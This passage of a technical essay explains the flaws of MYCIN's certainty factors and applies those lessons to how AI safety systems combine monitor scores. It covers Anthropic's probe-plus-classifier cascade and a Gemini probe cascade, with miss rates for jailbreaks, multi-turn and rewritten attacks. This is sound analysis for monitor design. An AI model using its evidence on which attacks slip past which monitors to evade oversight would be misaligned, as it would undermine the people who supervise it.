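Both principles fail in a longer version of the burglar alarm story. After the two calls, Mr. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and he hears a radio report of one. He should now be more confident that the alarm is ringing but less confident that there has been a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. But the rule "if the alarm is ringing, then there is a burglary (0.99)" raises belief in a burglary whenever belief that the alarm is ringing rises. The CF for a burglary goes from 0.94 to 0.99 when rules are added for the newscast and the earthquake. Detachment fails here because what the alarm implies about a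 burglary depends on why Mr. Holmes believes it is ringing.

One repair is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a CF of −0.7, but that rule gives the wrong result when neither neighbour has called. With no alarm to explain, news of an earthquake should leave Holmes's belief in a burglary unchanged, but the rule lowers it. The correct effect of the news depends on whether the neighbours have called, which violates locality. To get every case right, Holmes would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and newscast, much like Clancey's proposal for the umbrella.

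Heckerman retells an example from the researcher Max Henrion about evidence from a shared source. After the Chernobyl disaster, someone hears on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands of people have died, then learns that all three reports come from one telephone interview. Suppose each report alone deserves a CF of 0.6, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The formula combines the three into a CF of 0.936, a ratio of about 16. If the outlets only repeated the interview, the second and third reports add no evidence and the CF should stay at 0.6. The formula gives 0.936 either way because it has no input for where a report came from. It overcounts positively correlated evidence and undercounts negatively correlated evidence.

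### Confusing belief with change in belief

Even with independent evidence, the formula needs changes in belief as inputs, but MYCIN's experts often supplied their final beliefs instead. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, trace the confusion to the original description of certainty factors. Shortliffe and Buchanan had pointed out that a CF is close to P(h|e), the final belief, when the hypothesis's prior probability is near zero. Interviewers also asked experts questions like "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", which naturally elicit a final belief.

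A final belief cannot also be a fixed number that applies whatever else is known, because then no other evidence could affect it and there would be nothing to combine. Horvitz and Heckerman consider a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 and a finding with a likelihood ratio of 99. The finding alone raises the probability to 0.5, so its CF under the original definition is about 0.5. If an equally strong finding has already raised the probability to 0.5, the new one raises it to 0.99, and its CF is 0.98.

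The resulting error can understate or overstate the evidence. In the streptococcus example, the findings raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, a likelihood ratio of 21. If the expert reports the final belief of 0.7, the formula treats it as a ratio of about 3.3, which greatly understates the evidence. If the probability had started at 0.5 and risen to 0.7, the true ratio would have been 2.3, and the formula would have overstated the evidence.

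INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, had the same problem as MYCIN. Its builders asked experts to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly a finding should suggest a disease. The builders described this rating as "somewhat analogous to a posterior probability" and then added the ratings together.

The GLASGOW DYSPEPSIA system had already avoided the confusion by adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios, which the philosopher Charles Peirce had called "weights of evidence" in 1878. Heckerman advised asking the expert how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The expert could also assume that the hypothesis has a prior probability of one half and estimate its probability given the finding. Either method gives a likelihood ratio.

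### The builders' reply and belief networks

MYCIN's builders accepted much of the criticism. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they agree that Adams had identified the assumptions correctly. They also agree that certainty factors might have failed if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, but it treated for a group of leading candidates. Some of the builders still preferred one number per rule to a sounder method that required two or more. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether they were modelling how doctors think or how doctors ought to think, they answered that they wanted a program that made good decisions and were doing neither. Adams accepted that MYCIN worked, probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, but he expected the model to do worse in many other fields.

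The assumption was also less hidden than the critics sometimes implied. In his thesis, Shortliffe had told rule writers to put dependent findings into a single rule and to check new rules for interactions. This is a reasonable defence, though the advice worked only if people noticed the dependence. In a memo of January 1976, Shortliffe admitted that the group often broke a simpler requirement, that the certainty factors of mutually exclusive hypotheses should add up to no more than 1.

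The belief network, also called a Bayesian network, followed as a remedy. Shortliffe himself came to support it, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman recommend it as a practical way to build expert systems that overcomes many of the limits of certainty factors. In his memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023), Heckerman recalls arriving at Stanford in the early 1980s and hearing that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. The wider field took about another six years to accept it.

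A belief network is a diagram of arrows between uncertain events, with a table of probabilities for each event. In Heckerman's network for the alarm story, the arrows run from causes to effects:

```
Burglary        Earthquake
       \        /        \
        v      v          v
         Alarm        Radio newscast
        /      \
       v        v
Watson's call   Gibbons's call
```

Each event needs probabilities only for the combinations of events with arrows pointing to it. The alarm needs four: 0.01 if nothing has happened, 0.95 after a burglary, 0.2 after an earthquake and 0.96 after both. Each call needs two. Watson calls with a probability of 0.8 if the alarm is ringing and 0.4 if it is not, and Gibbons with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.04, which give the likelihood ratios of 2 and 10. Multiplying the tables together produces the full joint distribution:

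P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) P(b) P(a|e, b) P(n|e) P(w|a) P(g|a)

Each letter is the initial of an event in the diagram, with n for the newscast. Six true-or-false events would normally require 63 numbers, but this network needs 12. The certainty-factor version needs five, one for each rule.

Calculations from Heckerman's tables show where certainty factors work and where they fail. The last column uses Heckerman's identity to express the change from the starting probability of a burglary as a CF.

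| What Holmes has heard | Probability of alarm | Probability of burglary | CF for burglary from MYCIN's rules | CF for burglary from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Both calls | 17% | 0.16% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 73% | 0.06% | 0.99 | 0.83 |

After the two calls, the methods agree almost exactly on the change in belief. A CF of 0.94 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 16, but a burglary was so unlikely at the start that its probability is still only 0.16%. Reading 0.94 as a probability would overstate the chance of a burglary by a factor of almost 600. After the newscast, the methods disagree even about the direction of the change. The network lowers the probability of a burglary because it represents the earthquake as a competing cause of the alarm.

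Belief networks still depend on independence assumptions, but each one is a missing arrow that the builder chose and other people can see and dispute. For example, the diagram has no arrow from the burglary to Watson's call, so in the network a burglary affects the call only through the alarm. If Holmes suspected that Watson was the burglar, he would add an arrow. In the Chernobyl case, arrows would run from the deaths to the interview and from the interview to the three reports, so the calculation would no longer count the same source three times.

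Networks also allow a weaker kind of modularity. In Heckerman and Horvitz's example, Holmes realises that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour may be playing a prank. He adds the date to the diagram with an arrow to the call, and has to reassess only the probabilities for that call. The main drawback is that an event with many direct causes needs a large table, because each true-or-false cause doubles the number of combinations.

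### The certainty-factor error

The certainty-factor error consists of seven mistakes, and a system can make some without the others. PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, avoided the first mistake below by using explicit likelihood ratios, but it still assumed conditional independence.

1. The inputs have no common meaning. One formula combines numbers that stand for different things, such as a probability, the strength of some evidence or the cost of being wrong.
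2. A final belief goes in as if it were a change in belief. The number already reflects a base rate, but the formula treats it as a likelihood ratio.
3. A change in belief comes out as if it were a final belief. Someone reads the combined number as a probability, or ranks hypotheses by it, without including their base rates.
4. The formula requires conditional independence, and nobody has checked for it. The evidence may share a source, or the hypothesis or its negation may cover several kinds of case with different error rates.
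5. One conclusion raises the next by a fixed amount, whatever the reason for believing the first. An innocent explanation for an alarm then counts as further evidence of a burglary.
6. Someone adds, removes or changes a component and leaves the other numbers as they were, because the system still runs.
7. The formula contradicts the stated definition of its inputs, so that no joint probability distribution can agree with both the inputs and the result.

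## Whether certainty factors led to worse decisions

MYCIN's builders answered the theoretical objections by pointing to its record of good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, asked eight specialists to judge the drugs that MYCIN and nine human prescribers had chosen for ten cases of meningitis. The specialists did not know which choices were the program's and gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65%. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that an earlier test on blood infections was harder to interpret because it was not blinded and its specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

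These ratings apply to the whole program, so good medical rules could have made up for a bad formula. In 1979, Clancey and his colleague Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases to find out how much the numbers on the rules mattered.

### Rounding the certainty factors

MYCIN stored certainty factors to three decimal places. Clancey and Cooper rounded them to coarser and coarser scales without changing the combining formula. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports how many of the ten cases kept the same list of likely organisms and how many kept the same treatment.

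| Values allowed for positive rules | Same organisms | Same treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Steps of 0.2 | 7 | 10 |
| Steps of 0.25 | 8 | 9 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 7 |

The last row shows a drastic change because, apart from rules that drew certain conclusions, MYCIN's most common certainty factors were 0.8 and 0.2, which round to 1 and 0 on this scale. Nine of the ten organism lists changed, but seven patients would still have received the same treatment. In the 1976 emails, Yu had said the meningitis rules were sensitive to their numbers, but he was mostly wrong about treatment, at least in these ten cases.

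MYCIN was insensitive partly because its chains of reasoning were short and their premises were often certain, so multiplying certainty factors along a chain changed little. MYCIN also seldom used the parallel formula, since one rule was often enough. One drug often covers many organisms, so a different list of organisms could lead to the same prescription.

The experiment is good evidence that MYCIN could work with crude inputs, but weak evidence for the formula. The formula rarely combined anything, so it had few chances to go wrong. Rounding also moves some numbers up and others down, whereas counting the same evidence twice always pushes the total in one direction. A better test of the formula would keep the inputs fixed and change how the program combines them.

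### Three methods with the same inputs

Heckerman ran such a test on Pathfinder, an expert system that identifies 51 diseases from lymph-node biopsies. Its first version used a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that can leave some belief uncommitted. The research group later switched the program to Bayes' rule without telling the pathologist who had supplied its knowledge. After running several cases, he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

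The formal comparison came in 1988, when Heckerman gave three methods the same inputs: the base rate of each disease and the probability of each finding given each disease (*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman 2013).

- Simple Bayes is the "idiot Bayes" method that MYCIN's builders had rejected.
- The odds-likelihood method multiplies likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to combining certainty factors under Heckerman's definition of them.
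- The naive Dempster–Shafer method takes the probability of a disease given each finding alone and combines these probabilities with x + y − xy, MYCIN's formula for positive evidence.

Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from a library of referrals, with no diagnosis repeated. A junior pathologist listed the findings, and the expert estimated the probability of each disease from that list. The gold standard was the best diagnosis according to those estimates, given how serious each possible mistake would be. Heckerman dropped two cases because the findings confused the expert and led two of the methods to assign zero to every disease.

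To put all mistakes on one scale, Heckerman measured their cost in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

| Method | Matches with the gold standard, out of 24 | Average cost of mistakes, in micromorts | Expert's rating, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Using the worst method instead of simple Bayes led to a loss of about 10,000 micromorts per patient, equivalent to an extra 1% chance of death. A permutation test gave this result a significance level of 0.004.

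The losing method used a formula meant for combining changes in belief, but applied it to final beliefs. Each input already included the disease's base rate, so the method counted the base rate again with every finding. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10% and a patient has twenty findings that are irrelevant to it. Each finding leaves the probability at 10%, but the formula combines the twenty inputs into a score of 0.88 (before the method rescales the scores to add up to 1). The method also ignored evidence against a disease. Even a finding that ruled out a disease gave an input of zero, which left that disease's score unchanged. Heckerman suspected that this second fault hurt the method's performance more.

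MYCIN did not have the second fault, because it used negative certainty factors for contrary evidence. The odds-likelihood method led to decisions as good as those from simple Bayes. The certainty-factor arithmetic therefore worked well when its inputs were likelihood ratios but badly when they were final beliefs, and MYCIN's experts supplied a mixture of the two.

Although the odds-likelihood method led to equally good decisions, its probabilities were usually worse. Suppose three diseases are equally likely at first, and each of many findings has a probability of 0.8 under the first disease, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. As findings accumulate, the probability of the first disease should approach 1. But the odds-likelihood method treats every finding as evidence for both the first and the second, so their probabilities both end up near one half. In five of the 24 cases,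 the expert preferred the odds-likelihood probabilities, apparently because both methods overcounted related findings and flatter probabilities partly corrected for this.

The differences in probability rarely affected the decision because, in 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis. MYCIN benefited similarly from drugs that covered many organisms.

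The study is limited because one pathologist supplied the knowledge, the costs and the gold standard, and because a few serious mistakes account for much of the average cost. Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields.

Simple Bayes still assumes conditional independence. Heckerman (1991) later estimated the effect of this assumption in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* by comparing a version of Pathfinder that assumed independence with one that modelled the dependencies between findings. On 53 cases, modelling the dependencies raised the number of correct diagnoses from 47 to 50 and cut the average loss from mistakes from 340 to 16 micromorts, with a significance level of 0.08. Some of this improvement came from better probability estimates, since the expert found it easier to judge one finding when he could take another as given.

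The two studies used different cases and somewhat different valuations, but the loss from using final beliefs as inputs was about thirty times the loss from assuming independence. Assuming independence may have done little harm here because Pathfinder's builders had already merged findings that obviously went together, such as the size and the distribution of dead tissue.

### Conflicting evidence

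In both of Heckerman's studies, a single expert worked closely with the researchers. *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 2013), a paper from 1989, tested whether ordinary users could build accurate systems with each method. Sixty volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas learned to diagnose a fictitious machine from its temperature and pressure. The machine malfunctioned 90% of the time if both readings were high, 20% of the time if one was high and 10% of the time if neither was. The volunteers practised until they diagnosed about 85% of cases correctly, close to the best possible accuracy.

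Each volunteer then used one of six methods to build an expert system for the machine, and adjusted the system until satisfied with it. The researchers tested every system on thirty new cases.

| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when the readings conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Independence model | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 |
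| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When one reading was high and the other normal, the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems were right less than half the time. A system that always answered "working" would have been right in about 80% of these cases. Conflicting readings made up 30% of the cases the machine generated, so overall accuracy would be about 72% with EMYCIN and 83% with the independence model.

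The volunteers who used EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR understood the machine as well as the others. During training, they were no more likely than the others to predict a malfunction from conflicting readings. But the numbers they gave their systems for those readings were too high, averaging between 0.59 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 for the other methods. Vaughan and colleagues had no direct evidence of the cause, but they suspected that the volunteers could not tune their systems to handle both agreeing and conflicting readings.

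With MYCIN's formula, it is hard to choose certainty factors that work for every combination of readings. Suppose a builder writes one rule for high temperature and another for high pressure, and wants the two together to give a certainty factor of 0.8 for a malfunction. If the rules are equally strong, each needs a factor of about 0.55, so one high reading alone suggests a malfunction. The builder can add a negative rule for normal readings or a separate rule for two high readings, but each addition changes the totals for other cases. Systems with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than those without them.

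The independence model avoids this difficulty because it requires a probability of malfunction for each combination of readings. It assumes that the readings are independent of each other, but this matters only when it is uncertain whether a reading is high. Clancey had proposed much the same remedy for his umbrella rules, and both require too many numbers when there are many findings.

The study may be unfair to rule-based methods, because the volunteers had only brief training on a problem with two findings. An experienced builder might have done better. At least one volunteer built a very accurate system with each method.

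### What tuning can and cannot fix

Wise and Henrion proposed a way to measure the error that comes from the formula itself. A researcher states the rules as probabilities and fills in the rest of the joint distribution with the maximum-entropy method, which adds as little information as possible. The researcher then updates this distribution on the evidence, changing it as little as possible, and treats the result as the correct answer. Finally, the researcher translates the same rules into certainty factors, runs MYCIN's formulas and converts the output back into probabilities for comparison.

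They tried this on a small set of rules for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents, and called the results "primarily illustrative". In one test, neither MYCIN nor a simplified probability method that assumed independence was clearly more accurate. MYCIN's average error on the intermediate conclusions was 0.237, compared with 0.077 for the simplified method. On the final diagnoses, MYCIN's error was lower than it had been on the intermediate conclusions, but the simplified method's rose to 0.344.

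*The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems* (Wise, Perrin and colleagues, 2013) used the same standard but let a computer find the best numbers for each method. The study generated 109 random problems with two findings and one conclusion. After tuning, MYCIN's typical error was 0.048, the same as that of a simple linear equation, and PROSPECTOR's was 0.047. The independence model's error was 0.006.

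MYCIN's error depended almost entirely on how far a problem departed from additivity. Two findings are additive if

P(C | both) = P(C | first only) + P(C | second only) − P(C | neither)

In the machine experiment, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, but the true probability with two high readings is 0.9. The formula Wise and colleagues fitted to their results predicts an error of about 0.07 for a perfectly tuned MYCIN on a problem like this. That is much too small to explain the volunteers' results, so most of their difficulty probably came from choosing the numbers.

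These experiments suggest that an incoherent method does little harm if the findings usually agree, if one of them usually settles the question, or if the competing conclusions call for the same action. The danger is much greater if the meaning of one finding depends on another, or if the inputs already contain the base rate. A cutoff adds to the danger for cases near it, because a small error in the total can reverse the decision.

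Conditional independence does not guarantee accuracy. Wise (2013), in *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, generated problems that satisfied PROSPECTOR's independence assumptions exactly. On a scale where a linear equation scores 0 and a perfect method scores 1, PROSPECTOR scored 0.52 and the independence model scored 0.90, even though the problems violated the independence model's assumption. PROSPECTOR lost accuracy because it used a rough approximation whenever a finding was uncertain.

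An earlier paper, *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 2013), found something similar for MYCIN. It tested MYCIN on small sets of rules, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant random guessing. MYCIN was usually accurate, with scores from 0.517 to 0.998. Its lowest score came on a set where conditional independence held exactly. MYCIN ignores a rule whose premise is probably false, even when that should lower belief in the conclusion.

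Wise then built a version that corrected this fault. It scored 0.997 on the same set but only 0.011 on another, barely better than guessing. MYCIN's "and" rule uses the certainty factor of only one of its conditions, so with mixed evidence the corrected version could change its degree of belief by a large amount in the wrong direction. The original had often left the degree of belief unchanged in such cases, so its two faults had partly cancelled out. The original program's good performance therefore did not guarantee that it would still perform well after a change to one of its parts, even a change that corrected a real error.

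## How current safety systems combine classifier scores

Current safety systems mostly combine scores in one of four ways. They flag a case if any monitor flags it, take a vote, average the scores on the log-odds scale, or run a monitor that needs little compute first and one that needs more on only some of the cases. How well each method works depends on how often the monitors err on the same cases, as it did with certainty factors.

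### Flagging on any alarm

The simplest rule takes the highest score:

S = max(s₁, …, sₙ), and the system flags the case if S is above the threshold

Flagging an input when the maximum score exceeds a threshold is the same as giving every monitor that threshold and flagging the input if any monitor exceeds it. The scores therefore need a common scale. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which looks for unusual events in particle collisions, standardises each detector's scores before taking the maximum. Standardising makes the scores comparable but doesn't turn them into probabilities.

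Another solution is to give each kind of score its own threshold. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI developer Reflection AI does this with a probe that looks for cyber misuse in long sessions with its model Beam. The probe scores every chunk of a session (a single request, action or explanation), so the system has many scores to merge even with only one probe. The system subtracts one threshold from the scores of user requests and another from the scores of the model's replies, then takes the largest margin in the session. It flags the session if that margin reaches a set offset, which the researchers chose so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would be flagged.

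It makes sense to set the threshold on whole sessions, because every extra score is another chance of a false alarm. On test data, the probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in harmless sessions and 5.4% of the sessions. The published figures imply about 13 chunks per harmless session, so if false alarms were independent, the probe would have flagged roughly 10% of sessions. The actual rate was about half that, probably because false alarms tend to occur in the same sessions, although differences in session length may also contribute.

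The maximum rule misses fewer harmful cases when the monitors' errors are independent, because a case gets through only if every monitor misses it. Taking the maximum over steps can also miss a harmful plan in which no single step looks harmful. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards around defence in depth and monitoring of whole trajectories, to consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

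The highest score is a correct probability only if the lower scores add no further information. Reflection AI uses the highest score only to decide whether to flag, not as a probability.

### Voting

In a vote, each monitor returns a verdict v of 1 (flag) or 0 (pass), and the system flags the case if

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ k

Setting k to 1 means flagging a case when any monitor raises an alarm, and setting it to n means flagging only when all of them do. The table shows three monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones.

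| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one flags, independent errors | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two flag, independent errors | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag, independent errors | 27% | 0.0001% |
| Any of these rules, identical monitors | 10% | 1% |

Majority voting is attractive because it lowers both the false positive and false negative rates when the monitors' errors are independent, but it lowers neither when the monitors are identical. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a system that puts a group of voting judges after a safety classifier, and reports better precision at high recall. This is evidence that the judges helped, but it doesn't show that their errors were independent.

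The rule for combining judges' votes can change a safety result even when the model and the judges stay the same. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applies several rules to the same votes from three judges, including a plurality vote and a lenient rule that assigns the desirable label if any judge chose it. On models with one to two billion parameters, the safety repair being tested looked more successful under the lenient rule than under the plurality vote.

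A vote share is also a poor guide to the probability of harm. If the three monitors in the table are independent and one case in 1,000 is harmful, the probability of harm is about 0.09% with one flag, 45% with two and 99.9% with three.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a vote weighted by each model's accuracy, which treats the models as independent. It also describes a method that avoids this assumption by counting how often each label occurred with each pattern of votes. With 13 models there are 8,192 patterns, so the second method needs either a lot of labelled data or smoothed counts.

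### Averaging logits

Votes discard the strength of each score, which averaging keeps. The usual form works with logits:

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ, with weights that add up to 1

In the pesticide case, averaging the logits of the scores 0.30, 0.85 and 0.70 gives 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a plain average. The difference is much larger when one monitor is very confident. Scores of 0.5 and 0.0001 have a plain average of 0.25, but averaging their logits gives 0.01. One confident "harmless" score can therefore almost override the other monitor's score, much as a single contrary rule could in the early version of MYCIN.

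Under Bayes' rule, each independent monitor contributes the full logarithm of its likelihood ratio. An equally weighted average of two monitors counts only half of each, though it counts the base rate exactly once if both scores are calibrated to the same traffic. If the second monitor gives the same score as the first, the average doesn't change, as if the two scores were repeated readings of one piece of evidence.

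*CRC-Screen* (2026), a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, fits a logistic regression to three hazard signals. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the training data determine how much the score rises when the signals agree. The system doesn't allow negative weights, because a stronger warning from one signal should never lower the hazard score.

Averaging can work well. *DataShield* (2026) filters risky examples out of fine-tuning data using risk scores from several models, and compares the minimum, maximum and mean of those scores. The mean gave the lowest harm score for all four models tested. For Qwen3-4B, for example, filtering whole examples gave harm scores of 31.5 with the minimum, 27.9 with the maximum and 16.1 with the mean. The comparison averages risk scores rather than logits, so it supports averaging in general more than it supports averaging logits.

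### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running the costly monitor on only some of the cases. In the basic version, the first monitor either clears a case or escalates it, and the second monitor then decides. If the first monitor misses a share m₁ of harmful cases, the cascade's miss rate is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

where m₂ is the second monitor's miss rate among the harmful cases that reach it. The dependence between the monitors is hidden in m₂, which may differ from the second monitor's miss rate on all harmful cases.

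Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade, which blocks a case only when both monitors flag it, misses 19% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 0.01% of harmless ones. If the monitors are identical, it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 1%. Overlap in the monitors' misses therefore reduces the cascade's misses, but overlap in their false alarms increases its wrongful blocks. The effects are reversed in a system that flags a case when either monitor does. An engineer needs to know how errors overlap among harmful cases and among harmless cases, since one overall correlation would mix the two.

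Designers give the first monitor a low threshold so that it misses fewer harmful cases, since escalating a harmless case only uses more compute. The two stages can also check for different things. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first tier of an OpenAI system only checks whether content is related to biology. Nearly every harmless biology question will then reach the second stage, so the second classifier's false-alarm rate on biology questions matters more than its rate on ordinary traffic.

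OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for its more recent GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system combines a cascade with an average. The company's previous design used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The new classifier was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced the smaller one with a probe.

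The final system runs as follows:

1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations while Claude writes, and smooths its logits over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it.
2. If the probe's score passes an escalation threshold, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system averages the two logits, weighted 0.55 to 0.45 in the probe's favour, and refuses if the result is too high.

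Averaging keeps the probe's evidence after the classifier has run, which a basic cascade would discard.

The researchers had tested the weights in earlier experiments with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. For each pair of monitors, they chose the weight that minimised attack success on the test set, which held about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. Choosing a weight on the test set makes the reported result look a little better than it should. The bias is probably small, because they chose only one number for each pair and equal weights did almost as well for the pairs that included a probe.

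Combining the probe with the small external classifier worked much better than combining two external classifiers, which gave only a modest gain. To explain this, the researchers compared how the monitors ranked the red-team exchanges. The rank correlation between the probe and the small classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers, even though all three were trained on data from the same distribution.

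Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that the probe and the classifier are complementary. The comparison supports this for attacks, but a lower correlation does not make the two monitors independent. The comparison also does not show how often both monitors flag the same harmless traffic, which matters for a cascade.

The researchers set thresholds by counting flags, for example to meet their 0.1% refusal target on WildChat, and did not treat the merged score as a probability. For the earlier two-classifier cascade, they set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. That threshold sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

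The final system ran as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 and flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the full system would flag about 500. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any correct refusals.

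The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
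| Probe, then average with classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If its true rate were the same as the two-classifier cascade's, red-teamers would still have found at most one about half the time. The saving in compute is much clearer. The final system used about an eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade and showed no sign of weaker protection, though it refused slightly more traffic.

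### The Gemini probe cascade

Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and let it decide the easy cases in both directions:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, pass the prompt.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, follow the verdict of a prompted language model.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt.

Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange on its own but can't refuse one. The Gemini probe can do either on its own, and when it is uncertain about a prompt, the language model's verdict replaces its score. The output is a decision, so there is no merged probability to interpret. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and the researchers write that their findings informed the deployment. The figures below come from their experiments.

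The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash make quite different mistakes:

| Test prompts | Probe's error rate | Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts (false alarms) | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions (false alarms) | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks (misses) | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts (misses) | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns (misses) | 26.3% | 13.5% |
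| Known jailbreaks (misses) | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model (misses) | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers summarise such results in one weighted error, with a weight of 50 on false alarms from ordinary traffic, 5 on misses and 2 on false alarms from harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. The ranking reversed when misses had a weight of 1 and thresholds were set to match, with the same type of probe at 0.88% and Flash at 1.32%.

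A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. At the cascade's lowest error, the probe deferred 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix.

Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have given an error of about 2.59%, close to the probe's own. The cascade did better because it sent the prompts whose probe scores were in the middle of the range. This works if the probe's mistakes are concentrated there and Flash classifies those prompts correctly. Past a certain point, deferring more prompts increased the error, so the probe was more accurate than Flash on prompts with extreme scores.

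To find the best thresholds, the researchers sort prompts by the probe's score and compare, for each prompt, the loss if the probe decides with the loss if the language model decides. They start with the language model deciding every prompt, then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing the end that adds the least loss. This method uses both monitors' results on the same prompts, so it accounts for how their errors overlap without assuming independence, whereas certainty factors had no equivalent step.

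The evidence for the improvement is weak. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the researchers calculated the cascade's error bars by assuming that the two monitors' uncertainties are independent. They also drew the final cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one parameter.

### Two scores of 9%

The rules can give very different results for the same scores. For example, suppose one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, and two monitors each give a particular exchange a calibrated score of 9%.

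If the monitors are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 91%. Each score alone raises the odds from 1:999 to 9:91, a likelihood ratio of about 99. Multiplying the prior odds by 99 twice gives odds of about 9.8:1.

Applying MYCIN's formula to the two probabilities gives 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.0081, or about 17%. This repeats the old mistake of treating final beliefs as changes in belief. With the correct certainty factors of 0.99, the formula again leads to 91%.

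Averaging the logits gives 9%, and so does taking the maximum.

To see when each answer would be right, imagine a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each monitor gives 10,000 exchanges a score of 9% and the rest a score near zero. Of those 10,000, 900 are harmful and 9,100 are harmless. If the monitors' misses are independent, 810 harmful exchanges get 9% from both. The probability that an exchange with two 9% scores is harmful then depends on how many harmless exchanges also get 9% from both.

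| Harmless exchanges that both monitors score at 9% | Share of each monitor's false alarms | Probability of harm | Rule that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.9% | 91% | Independent evidence |
| 910 | 10% | 47% | None of these |
| 3,900 | 43% | 17% | MYCIN's formula on probabilities |
| 8,190 | 90% | 9% | Average of logits, or maximum |

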